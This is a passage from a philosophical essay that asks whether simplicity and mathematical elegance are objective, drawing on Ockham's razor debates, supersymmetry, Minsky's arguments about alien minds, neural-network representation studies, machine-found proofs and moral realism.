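If all bit strings of a given length are equally likely, preferring simple continuations predicts the next bit no better than preferring complicated ones. For example, if the first two bits of a three-bit string are 0, the only possibilities left are 000 and 001. They are equally likely, so someone who predicts that the pattern will continue is right half the time, as is someone who predicts that it will break. The same holds in a longer string after a thousand 0s.

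But giving every string the same probability is a strong assumption about the world. It is equivalent to being certain that a fair coin produced every bit. Almost all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so someone who made this assumption would be nearly certain in advance that there were no patterns to find.

Ignorance can also be uniform in a different way. Suppose the four possible numbers of 1s in a three-bit string (none, one, two or three) are equally likely, and so are the strings with the same number of 1s. Then 000 has a probability of 1/4 and 001 has a probability of 1/12. After two 0s, the chance of a third is

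(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

Both assumptions treat something as uniform, but only the second allows learning from the past. The theorem therefore shows that logic alone doesn't favour simple hypotheses, though simplicity may still be useful in the actual world.

### Kelly and Sober on Ockham's razor

Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence. The philosopher Kevin Kelly defended it in "A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity" (2007) without assuming that the world is probably simple. He argued that following it minimises the greatest number of times an inquirer might have to change their mind before reaching the truth.

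Suppose physicists want to know how many kinds of a certain particle exist. The number is finite and each kind will show up eventually, but no one knows when. A follower of Ockham's razor always answers with the number of kinds seen so far. If there is one kind, she says "none" until it appears and then "one", so she changes her mind once.

Suppose a scientist says there are no particles of a certain kind until she sees one, while a rival says there is one before seeing any. If no particle appears, he must eventually switch to "none", or he would never find the truth if there were no such particles. If a particle then turns up, he has to switch back to "one". He has now changed his mind twice, while she has changed hers once. The same could happen to anyone who guesses ahead of the evidence.

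Kelly defines simplicity by which discoveries could force a change of mind, so the argument doesn't depend on the inquirer's language. It does depend on the question and on whether she minds changing her answer. It gives no reason to believe that the simplest theory is true or even probable, and someone who follows Ockham's razor is no less likely to be wrong today than someone who doesn't.

Statisticians have a different defence, which applies to theories with adjustable parts. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the exact sequence has a probability of 1/1,024. If the coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability is 1/2,772. The evidence therefore favours the simpler hypothesis by about 2.7 to 1, because the flexible one spreads more of its probability over results that did not happen. Physicists call this advantage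 the Occam factor.

Profumo objects that the Occam factor depends on an assumed range of parameter values, and there are often no independent grounds for choosing that range. If the coin's bias could only be between 0.45 and 0.55, the simpler hypothesis would lose almost all its advantage. Experience with other coins can suggest a suitable range, but physicists have no experience of other universes to suggest one for the constants of nature.

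The philosopher Elliott Sober argued more generally, in "Let's Razor Ockham's Razor" (1990) and later work, that simplicity is not evidence for a theory by itself and supports one only given certain assumptions about the subject. Biologists, for example, often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose two species share a trait, which either arose once in a common ancestor or arose twice independently. If each origin has a probability of 1/100, a single origin is 100 times as probable as two, but if each has a probability of 9/10, it is only about 1.1 times as probable.

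The preference for simplicity can even mislead. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that when some lineages change much faster than others, the tree with the fewest changes can be wrong, and more data of the same kind will only make biologists more confident in the wrong tree. These cases fit well with Sober's view, which implies that an agent needs to know something about a subject before it can tell whether simplicity is evidence there, and how strong that evidence is.

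### Naturalness and supersymmetry

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that trust in beauty had misled particle physicists. One of her main targets was naturalness, the expectation that a good theory does not need finely adjusted numbers. The Higgs boson's mass seems to violate this expectation. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, quantum effects can add enormous corrections to this mass. If the theory holds up to the energies at which gravity becomes important for single particles, the corrections have to cancel to about thirty digits to leave the measured mass of 125 GeV (a unit of mass and energy).

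Supersymmetry would make the cancellation automatic. It extends the symmetries of space and time by giving every known particle a partner whose corrections cancel the particle's own. The cancellation is natural only if the partners are not too heavy, so many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find new particles at around 1,000 GeV. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found no partners. Under common assumptions, its experiments have ruled out gluinos, the partners of the particles that bind quarks together, lighter than roughly 2,000 GeV. Profumo, writing in June 2026, treats the expectation of new physics near 1,000 GeV as a failed prediction.

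Hossenfelder's main objection is about probability. To call a set of numbers an unlikely coincidence, physicists need to know how likely other numbers were, and they have observed only one universe. The usual measure of tuning avoids probabilities. If a theory uses an input x to predict a quantity O, the measure is

Δ = |d ln O / d ln x|

If Δ is 48, raising x by 1 per cent changes O by about 48 per cent. Physicists consider a theory natural if Δ is close to 1 and finely tuned if Δ is large. But Δ depends on which quantity they treat as the input. Suppose O = e^(−x) and the observed value of O requires x = 48, so that Δ = 48. If the input is u = e^(−x) instead, then O = u and Δ = 1, although both versions make the same prediction.

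Profumo accepts that the number depends on such choices but thinks something objective remains. He applied the measure to theories of how dark matter formed and found that they fall into three classes, according to how steeply the predicted amount depends on the inputs. Black holes from the early universe appear in all three, depending on how they formed, so the measure does not reflect what the dark matter is made of. He claims that a theory's class stays the same under every admissible choice of inputs, but this requires a rule that excludes inputs like u. His rule is to use the quantities that a theory specifies independently, and he admits that this is a convention.

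He also thinks Hossenfelder combines several ideas under one name. In Gerard 't Hooft's version, a small number is natural if setting it to zero would give the theory more symmetry, because the symmetry then keeps corrections small. The electron's mass meets this condition. The philosopher Porter Williams defends another version, in which events at low energies should not depend on the details of physics at much higher energies. This has held for many other quantities, so on Williams's account the missing particles are a surprise about how nature works, and physicists didn't expect them merely as a matter of taste.

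Williams's defence is convincing for the Higgs boson, but it does more to show that supersymmetry is irrelevant to the debate about beauty than to support beauty as a guide to truth. If physicists expected the new particles for structural reasons, we learn little from their absence about whether elegant theories tend to be true, and we would have learned just as little from their discovery.

Others defend supersymmetry itself, arguing that the partners may be too heavy for the LHC or may decay in ways that are hard to detect. But heavier partners weaken the original argument, because making them ten times heavier requires a cancellation about a hundred times finer. Defenders of beauty can also say that the version physicists tested was never very elegant. Exact supersymmetry would give each particle and its partner the same mass, which experiments ruled out long ago, and the simplest realistic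 version needs about a hundred extra parameters to make the masses differ. This reply would be more convincing if physicists had made it before the searches failed. An upgraded LHC, due to start around 2030, will extend the searches, but no collider can rule out partners that are too heavy for it to produce.

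## Whether other kinds of mind would find the same ideas

The physicists who trusted beauty and the critics who blamed it for wasted years all had human brains and had learned much the same mathematics. No other kind of mathematician is known, so the claim that any intelligence would recognise elegance and efficiency has to rest on indirect evidence. Some of this evidence concerns limits that any mind would face, and some comes from other animals and from machines.

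### Minsky's two arguments

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with intelligent aliens who were willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new and hard problems quickly, such as how to build a spaceship. His argument doesn't cover coral animals, which build on a larger scale than the pyramids but can't switch to a different problem.

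Minsky first argues that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. If a creature took in each scene as an indivisible whole, it could learn nothing from experience, because it would almost never see the same scene twice. A scene with 50 features that may each be present or absent has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, or about a quadrillion. To learn, the creature must divide scenes into objects that stay the same while other things change. Minsky argues similarly that it needs goals, subgoals and a way to allocate scarce resources.

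Minsky's second argument, which he calls the sparseness principle, is that simple processes rarely produce two things that are nearly alike but not identical. He based this partly on an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand Turing machines, starting with those that have the fewest rules. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Minsky saw this as the beginning of counting. He concluded that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will find counting long before it finds anything similar but different.

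He also invites the reader to build an arithmetic that leaves out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 must equal something else, say 5. That makes 5, 7 and 9 even numbers, and 5 + 5 has to equal 9. The number 5 now behaves exactly as 4 used to, 6 behaves as 5 did, and only the names have changed. Treating two different numbers as equal causes bigger problems. If 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, so adding to a pile can make it smaller. Clocks use systems of this kind, but no one could use them to keep track of sheep.

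Minsky's explanation is that there are very few short sets of rules, while each can have a vast number of consequences. If someone changes those consequences slightly, usually no short set of rules produces the altered version. The same kind of counting shows why most long strings have no short program that produces them.

### Does the search depend on the encoding?

The order of Minsky's list depends on how he wrote the machines down. Under one common convention, there are 64 Turing machines with one working state and two symbols, 20,736 with two states and about 16.8 million with three. A few thousand machines would not include all those with two states. As with Kolmogorov complexity, someone could also design a notation that puts a machine with quite different behaviour first.

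A fairer test uses another natural notation that no one rigged. Stephen Wolfram surveyed the simplest cellular automata in the 1980s. Each is a row of cells, black or white, in which every cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. There are only 256 such rules, so a survey can cover them all. In rule 254, a single black cell grows into a longer and longer black block, which resembles Minsky's counting machines. In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black, the first four rows are

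1

101

10001

1010101

These rows mark the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. Matthew Cook proved that another of the 256 rules, rule 110, can carry out any computation. The beginnings of counting therefore appear again in a different notation, which supports Minsky, but here other interesting behaviour appears among the same simple rules.

Lengthening a string also gives only a next number, not multiplication, and without multiplication there are no primes for Euclid's proof to be about. The example of the missing 4 is stronger because it doesn't depend on any encoding. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that two systems match item for item if each has a first item, has a next item for every item with no two sharing the same one, never returns to the first item, and contains nothing that can't be reached from it. Any creature that counts without end therefore has the same whole numbers as we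 do, even if it names them differently.

Minsky's second anecdote is less reliable. As a boy he tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, failed, and later concluded that no such arithmetic exists. But three directions on a plane, 120 degrees apart, can serve as the signs 1, ω and ω². One step in each direction leads back to the start, so the three signs cancel together as plus and minus do. They also multiply consistently, since ω × ω = ω² and ω × ω² = 1. The result is the complex numbers, which Minsky mentions as a system with four signs. This does not undermine his principle, because the search for something new still led to a structure mathematicians already had. But it shows that a failed search is weak evidence that something does not exist.

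Minsky calls his own arguments very weak. He concedes that they may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival and control of their surroundings. He also concedes that the sparseness principle must fail at some point, because complicated things have many variants. Elegant proofs are probably complicated enough for it to fail. An alien that shared our numbers could follow Euclid's proof, but the sparseness principle doesn't imply that it would prefer that proof to a longer one.

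### Rescher's jellyfish

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued against expecting aliens to share our science in "Extraterrestrial Science", which appeared in the same 1985 collection as Minsky's essay. He held that a science results from the interaction between nature and a particular kind of inquirer. This was his reply to the common argument that aliens must arrive at the same science because they live in the same universe, under the same laws. Creatures with other senses, needs and surroundings would notice different things, ask different questions, and sort what they found into concepts that might not match ours.

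In his most vivid example, jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea would have few solid objects to count or measure. They might compare quantities as more or less without assigning numbers, and their geometry might deal with flexible shapes rather than fixed lengths. Their mathematics need not contradict human mathematics.

Dedekind's theorem applies only to creatures that count, so it does not answer this objection. Minsky's argument from limited resources is a better reply. The jellyfish must still decide whether food is worth the effort of reaching it, and if they build radio transmitters they must keep track of materials. But comparison is enough for many decisions, and Minsky does not prove that a technological species needs exact numbers.

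Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to. Minsky argues persuasively that a concept as rigid as whole number can't vary much among those who have it, and Rescher that a species' circumstances influence which concepts it forms and which questions it pursues. Minsky's argument isn't enough to show that any intelligence would recognise mathematical elegance and computational efficiency, because two species could agree on every theorem they both considered and still consider mostly different ones.

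### Flowers, insects and people

Deutsch thinks flowers are evidence that very different minds can recognise the same beauty. Flowers evolved to attract insects, and insects evolved to recognise flowers. Deutsch argues that signals within a species can rely on arbitrary tastes that sender and receiver both inherited, which is why many animals' courtship displays don't appeal to people. Flowers and insects share no such inheritance. A flower's signal has to be easy for a very different creature to recognise and hard for other plants to imitate, and Deutsch proposes that the best way to do this was to meet objective standards of beauty. This would explain why people like flowers too, although flowers did not evolve to please people.

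The obvious alternative is that human and insect vision share some features. Bees see ultraviolet and are poor at seeing red, but like people, they pick out edges, strong contrasts and saturated colours against green leaves. In 1996 Martin Giurfa, Birgit Eichmann and Randolf Menzel showed that honeybees can learn to choose symmetrical patterns, including ones they have not seen before. If any eye that must find objects against a background works in some of these ways, a signal that is conspicuous to one species will often be conspicuous to another, even if beauty is not objective.

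The choice of examples also favours Deutsch. People have bred garden roses and tulips to suit human taste for centuries. Some wild flowers smell of rotting meat, which attracts flies across the same gap between species but repels people. Wind-pollinated plants such as grasses and oaks, which have no insects to attract, mostly have drab flowers. Deutsch would expect this, but so would anyone who thinks that flowers attract people by being conspicuous.

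Deutsch replies that simple features such as symmetry and bright colour explain too little, because many things have them without being beautiful. A road sign, for example, is symmetrical, brightly coloured and easy to see. He also likens the gap between two people to the gap between a flower and an insect. Each human mind holds much knowledge that no other mind has, so an artist who wants to reach strangers can't rely entirely on shared biology or culture, and may have to use objective standards as well.

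The point about road signs is fair, but it shows only that the list of shared visual features is incomplete. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find a feature that makes flowers beautiful to people, that insects respond to, and that has nothing to do with how eyes detect things. Deutsch doesn't identify one. Even if someone did, the result would not carry over easily to proofs, because bees choose flowers by sight and smell, without having to follow an argument as the reader of a proof does.

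### Human mathematics as the compressible part

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) instead look for a property that separates the mathematics people discover and value from formal mathematics, meaning every valid deduction from some axioms. They propose that the human part, a tiny fraction of the whole, is the part that definitions and lemmas can compress.

Their model is the ordinary way of writing numbers. Someone who had only the symbol 1 would need 999,999 of them to write 999,999. Giving names to ten, a hundred and so on makes it possible to write the number as nine of each power of ten from 1 to 100,000, or 54 symbols. Giving a name to every square number does even better, because Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. But it requires far more names:

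| Numbers that have names | Names needed up to a million | Symbols needed for 999,999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 999,999 |
| Powers of ten | 7 | 54 |
| Squares | 1,000 | 4 |

Powers of ten are a good compromise for a mind with limited memory. Each extra symbol multiplies the range of numbers the notation can cover, so the number of names grows only as the logarithm of that range.

Naming works much less well for strings in which order matters. There are so many long strings that a modest set of named pieces cannot shorten all of them by much. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only as a power of that length, names can shorten the hardest strings by no more than a constant factor. They model formal mathematics as a whole with these strings, and the human part of it with numbers.

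Researchers tested the idea by expanding every definition and theorem in an October 2025 version of Mathlib, which had about 460,000 items, until only Lean's basic terms were left. Each additional layer of definitions roughly doubled the expanded length. The length of the text people had written hardly changed, with a median of about 50 to 120 tokens from the bottom of the library up to about 300 layers. One result in algebraic geometry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms.

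This compression is more restricted than Kolmogorov complexity, because it only names a part and reuses the name. A short program generates the digits of π, but no one knows a set of repeated blocks that would shorten them. The restriction makes the measure a more realistic account of human thought, and anyone can check it, which is not true of the length of the shortest program.

The measurements support the hypothesis less than they might seem to, because doubling with depth happens whenever each new item uses two items from the layer below, whether or not the items are interesting. Defining A as 1 + 1, B as A + A, C as B + B and so on would produce the same exponential curve from a worthless library. Aksenov and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that some theorems with very short statements and enormous proofs would score highly for compression although few people would care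 about them.

The study also had no sample of non-human mathematics to compare with Mathlib. The claim that most formal mathematics resists compression rests on widely held but unproved assumptions about computational difficulty. One such assumption is that, for most long logical formulas that can't be satisfied, no proof of this fact is much shorter than a check of every case. Mathlib also fits the number model only approximately. In its simplest form, the model predicts that all named items have about the same written length, so written length should be unrelated to expanded length. In Mathlib, however, items that are longer as written also tend to be longer when expanded. Aksenov and colleagues suggest this is because the library mixes true building blocks with ordinary results that use them.

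### Why faster machines would still need definitions

Even if the hypothesis is right, it might describe only a human limitation, since a mind with far more memory and speed might not need to compress anything. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) answer in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that machines a billion times faster than people would still have to keep to compressible paths.

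If each layer of definitions doubles the length, a machine a billion times faster can unpack only about 30 more layers, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Mathlib has about 300. A computer that processed 10¹⁸ terms a second for the age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10³⁵, a negligible fraction of 10¹⁰⁴. Any mind that obeys the laws of physics and reaches modern algebraic geometry must therefore use definitions, or something that serves the same purpose.

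This is the best argument so far for a limited form of convergence. Minsky made general remarks about scarce resources, whereas this argument rests on a gap so large that no plausible advance would close it. That gap gives every bounded mathematician an instrumental reason to care about achieving much with little.

But two species that both need to compress might still develop different parts of mathematics, because formal mathematics may contain many compressible regions. Barkeshli and colleagues call it a bold claim that the course of mathematics is predetermined, and they decline to assume it. They compare mathematics with the history of life, in which natural law sets limits but chance events decide much of what happens within them. They also expect different reasoners to find different definitions useful. A superhuman mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page account of Andrew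 Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while people need more than a hundred pages.

How hard a theorem is to prove also depends on the choice of axioms. Two formal systems can prove the same statements with proofs of enormously different lengths, and in some cases no computable function bounds how much longer a proof becomes when translated from one system to the other. A theorem with a short proof in one system may be out of reach in practice in the other. Barkeshli and colleagues hope that someone will find a picture of mathematics that does not depend on the foundations, but they don't claim to have one.

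In one thought experiment, two groups of mathematicians can't communicate, but each has an oracle that answers any mathematical question. Both groups would learn quickly, but it is an open question whether they would learn the same things or drift further apart. If they drifted apart, the oracle's answers would still be objective, but the groups would know different mathematics because they had asked different questions.

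### Neural networks that group things alike

Artificial neural networks bring us closer to observing whether other kinds of mind would find the same ideas. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation, and gives similar items similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that different networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

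Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Instead, for each item, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest items in each network and counted how many appeared in both sets. Suppose they had used only three neighbours, and one network placed a picture of a cat nearest to a lion, a tiger and a dog, while the other placed it nearest to a lion, a tiger and a sofa. Two of the three neighbours match, so the picture scores 0.67. The average score over all the pictures measures how alike the networks are.

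Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures to one network and their captions to another. Better language models were more similar to vision models, and the highest similarity score was about 0.16. That is low on a scale that runs to 1, but two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, since each picture has about a thousand possible neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

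The contravariance principle, as the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call it, is one reason to expect similarity. Hard tasks have few solutions compared with easy ones, so systems that succeed at hard tasks are more likely to resemble one another. This is close to Minsky's sparseness principle, with training in place of evolution.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different text models without any examples of matching items. This would be impossible if the models arranged their representations in completely unrelated ways. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity merely because they are larger. After they corrected for this, the similarity in overall arrangement mostly disappeared, though the networks still tended to place the same items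 near each other. Even that similarity can be coarse when the sample is small. Among a thousand assorted pictures, a cat's nearest neighbours will mostly be other animals, so two networks can match just by sorting pictures into rough categories.

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) applies this method to beauty, using photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality. It compares a vision network called DINOv2 with four others. The networks agreed more about the photographs people found beautiful than about the ugly or ambiguous ones. Rusnak concludes that beauty in images has a realist basis. He notes that one of the four, VICReg, was trained on pictures alone, so it could not have picked up the connection from human descriptions.

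The result has a simpler explanation. Highly rated photographs tend to have a clear subject, good light and a conventional composition, all of which make a picture easier for any network to classify. A blurred photograph of a cluttered room is less attractive and harder to classify. People also took and selected the pictures VICReg was trained on, so it could have picked up human taste without any text. Rusnak grants that how people make and choose images helps to form these representations. He regards the structure of beauty as objective but mediated by people, but his experiment cannot separate the objective part from the human part.

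The same problem affects most evidence from artificial networks, including language models' ratings of theorems. People usually photograph things that interest them, so even two networks trained on different photographs learn from data shaped by human choices. Their agreement shows that the data contain a strong common pattern, which may come from the world, from human habits or from both.

### The simplicity bias of networks

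Neural networks also seem biased toward simple functions before training. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied small networks that take seven bits and return one. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Functions picked uniformly at random would almost never repeat, and nearly all would have no pattern. When the researchers instead set the network's connections at random, simple functions, such as one that always returns 0, appeared repeatedly.

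The network's preference for simplicity resembles Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, except that no one wrote the preference into the network. That might suggest that any learning system would favour simplicity. Huh and colleagues give such a preference as one explanation for convergence, since two systems that both look for the simplest fit to the same data have fewer ways to differ.

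Later work shows that the preference for simple functions depends on the network's design. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that it comes from particular components, including the most common type of artificial neuron, and that networks with other components can favour complicated functions. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues changed how widely the strengths of the random connections varied. With large variation, the preference for simplicity weakened and the networks became worse at predicting new cases when the true pattern was simple. So a learning system need not prefer simple functions, but one that doesn't will do badly wherever the patterns are simple.

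Engineers kept the network designs that worked, and so selected for a preference for simplicity that suits their tasks. Natural selection could produce a similar preference in aliens if their surroundings were equally regular. That would make some preference for simplicity likely in any successful learner, though not the same measure of simplicity. The preference can also mislead networks, as it does people. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues found that networks often rely on the simplest clue available and ignore more complicated ones that predict the answer just as well. The claim that any intelligence would recognise elegance also requires more than learning a simple function, because a network that does so has not necessarily noticed that the function is simple.

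### Proofs that machines found

In 2026 machines began to settle problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so people now have a chance to see whether they recognise the ideas. One problem is how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have four such pairs, and four at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side of length 1 have five. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows more slowly than n¹⁺ᵟ for every δ above 0. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. According to Gangloff, who cites a 2026 paper by Alon and colleagues, mathematicians have since checked and digested it.

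Mathematicians could understand the counterexample, which counts against the idea that machines reason in ways people can't follow. But it is weak evidence that different minds converge on the same ideas, because people had posed the question and supplied the concepts. Gangloff points out that machine contributions so far have pursued fixed objectives within an existing framework. Mathematicians can also check and understand a construction without finding it elegant.

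A larger test came in October 2026, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, describe responses that ranged from enthusiasm to revulsion. They attribute the discomfort partly to the quantity of papers and partly to the fact that readers can no longer assume someone understood a result before publishing it. They don't attribute it to ugly mathematics, because they find explanations and unexpected connections in many of the papers. If they are right, mathematicians' coolness towards machine proofs is poor evidence about the proofs' elegance. A famous source can similarly raise the ratings of an unchanged proof.

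The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case. It states exactly where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the primes are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a written paper, and that the next day independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that the steps were valid.

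International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also said that no one yet fully understands it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

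Formal code is much longer than an ordinary proof of the same result, and a first proof is often clumsy whoever finds it, so the length of Claude's code does not show that Claude can do without the economy that people need. Claude also relied on human ideas. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, and Alpöge says he found a replacement for the step that does not carry over to whole numbers. Claude then worked out how long a chain of transformations the replacement required. If mathematicians eventually extract a short argument from the code, it will show that the proof could be shortened, but not that Claude would have preferred the shorter version.

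On the same day, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers are still checking it, and some have used AI to identify possible problems. If it is correct, it could be compared with the proof by Alpöge and Claude, who apparently worked on the same theorem separately from Masullo. Shared central ideas would suggest that there are few ways to prove the theorem. But both proofs draw on the same 160 years of human work on the hypothesis, which could also explain any similarity, so the comparison would be more informative if the ideas differed.

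### Machines without human mathematics

To remove the confound, we need to study machines that have learned no human mathematics. Some early systems come close. Barkeshli and colleagues describe Minimo, which invents conjectures and tries to prove them, using a language model trained only on its own results. It has discovered and proved theorems in elementary arithmetic. But its designers programmed it to prefer conjectures at the limit of what it can prove, and they gave it the axioms for whole numbers, so it is not surprising that it discovered facts about them.

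Future systems may be even less independent. Aksenov and colleagues want to measure compression so that machines exploring mathematics can stay near the human part. This is sensible if the aim is to produce results people can use. But if engineers reward machines for staying near human mathematics, the machines' agreement with human mathematicians will no longer be evidence of convergence.

Hadari and Koberda propose studying this question experimentally. They would build several communities of artificial mathematicians with different amounts of memory, ways of reasoning and standards, and compare the concepts they develop. They want to record each community's whole history, including its failures, because two communities might reach the same concept by different routes. They also distinguish what is logically possible in a system from what a community with given abilities could ever reach.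 A concept might be available to every community in principle but require more memory than some of them have.

Such an experiment could test much of what Minsky and Rescher had to argue without experiments. If communities that began without whole numbers kept inventing them, even when their tasks involved no solid objects, Rescher's jellyfish example would look less plausible. If communities with similar abilities but different histories developed unrelated concepts, that would show that compression constrains mathematics but does not determine its content. To learn about elegance, the experimenters would need to give each community several correct proofs of the same theorem and record which ones it kept and reused. Even then, a community might keep the shorter proofs only because they took up less memory.

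## The comparison with moral realism

Moral philosophers also ask whether people's judgements respond to anything independent of the people who make them. Nearly everyone thinks parents should look after their children, perhaps because it is true or because evolution favoured parents who did. Defenders of objective values often reply by comparing moral values with mathematics, where most people accept truths about things no one can see or touch.

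### From numbers to values

In its simplest form, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Some mathematical claims, such as "7 is prime", are true whatever anyone thinks.
2. These claims are not about physical things, and the facts they report cause nothing.
3. So a claim can be objectively true without being about anything physical.
4. Moral claims such as "cruelty is wrong", and aesthetic claims such as "Euclid's proof is elegant", could therefore be objectively true too.

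Most people accept the first premise, although the philosopher Hartry Field rejects it because he regards mathematics as a useful fiction. Platonists also accept the second, and the third follows. But the conclusion is only that moral and aesthetic claims could be objective. The claim that 7 is lucky isn't about anything physical either, and the argument gives no reason to believe it.

Mathematical claims also seem to differ from moral and aesthetic ones in how people check them. Anyone can confirm that 7 is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but there is no such procedure for cruelty or elegance. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane answers that proofs start from axioms, and that experts disagree about some of these. As Cowie reports in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, he adds that morality has its own obvious truths, such as that burning babies for fun is wrong.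 This is a good defence of morality, but elegance has no example as secure, since even the praise for Euclid's proof comes mostly from people who learned to admire it.

A more important difference is that moral facts, if there are any, seem to require people to act in certain ways regardless of what they want, while the fact that 7 is prime doesn't require anyone to do anything. Sceptics find this feature of moral facts one of the hardest to believe in. Mathematics therefore shows that objective facts need not be physical, but not that facts can require people to act.

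### Cuneo's argument from reasons for belief

In philosophy, a "companions in guilt" reply answers an argument against one subject by showing that it would count equally against another that few people would give up. Cowie holds that the second subject must share the feature that made the first suspect, and that giving up the second must have serious drawbacks.

Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, compared moral facts with facts about what people have reason to believe. In an earlier article, Cowie explains that these are a more promising companion than mathematical facts because, like moral facts, they seem to apply to people regardless of what those people want. A man who wants to think the worst of his neighbour still has good reason to believe that she is brave after he sees her rescue children from a fire.

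Cuneo argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about reasons for belief either. He holds that there are facts about reasons for belief and concludes that there are moral facts. From there he argues for moral realism. He supports the first premise by pointing out that the usual complaints about moral facts also apply to facts about reasons for belief. Both seem to bind people regardless of their desires, both fit awkwardly into a scientific picture of the world, and people disagree persistently about both. He supports the second premise by arguing that anyone who denies that there are reasons for belief has, by their own account, no reason to believe the denial.

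One reply compares reasons for belief with the rules of a game. The philosopher David Papineau accepts that moving your queen may be your best move in chess, but denies that this has any real authority over you. He thinks the same about judgements of what you ought to believe. On this view, facts about evidence are just facts about probability. For example, if one hillside in a thousand is on fire, but half of those with smoke above them are, then smoke is evidence of fire, whether or not anyone cares about fires.

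James Lenman, reviewing Cuneo's *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, imagines intelligent cows who find an accurate manual on catching fish. They admire its accuracy but have no use for it, while intelligent seals treat the same facts as advice. He suggests that people treat facts about evidence as the seals treat facts about fishing, because nearly everyone has an interest in getting things right.

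This reply lets a sceptic say that there is strong evidence against objective norms without saying that anyone ought to believe it. Cowie doubts that it removes norms completely, because if a belief is reasonable only when it is likely enough to be true, someone has to set that threshold, and the threshold is itself a norm. Campbell (2017) goes further in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, arguing that no one can coherently deny that reasons for belief have authority. He compares the denial to the absurd statement "it is raining, but I don't believe it". But even if people can't coherently deny a norm when deciding what to believe, the norm might still come from the nature of belief, so Campbell's argument alone would not show that the norm is independent of minds.

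### Simplicity and elegance as norms

"Prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well" looks like a rule of good reasoning. If Cuneo is right about such rules, every thinker might have reason to follow it. One objection is that simplicity is only a means to truth. People would then have reason to prefer simple theories only where such theories tend to be true, and not in cases like Felsenstein's, where the simplest family tree is the wrong one.

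A defender can ask how anyone knows where simple theories tend to be true. Past successes fit the hypothesis that simple theories do well, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that simple theories do well until 2100 and complicated ones do well afterwards. Anyone who chooses the first hypothesis for its simplicity is already relying on a preference for simplicity. Some such preference therefore seems to come before any evidence in its favour, which is the best reason to count it as a norm in its own right. However, the norm doesn't determine how to measure simplicity, so people who grew up with "grue" could follow it and still expect blue emeralds.

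Cuneo's argument applies less directly to the elegance of proofs. Euclid and Euler both proved that there are infinitely many primes, and preferring Euclid's proof gives no extra reason to believe the theorem, except that a short argument leaves less room for mistakes. Beauty by itself is also a weak companion for morality, because it fails Cowie's test that denying the companion must have serious consequences. Every theorem would still have its proof if no proof were objectively elegant, whereas it would be hard to see what scientists were doing if no one had any reason to believe anything.

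### The reliability challenge

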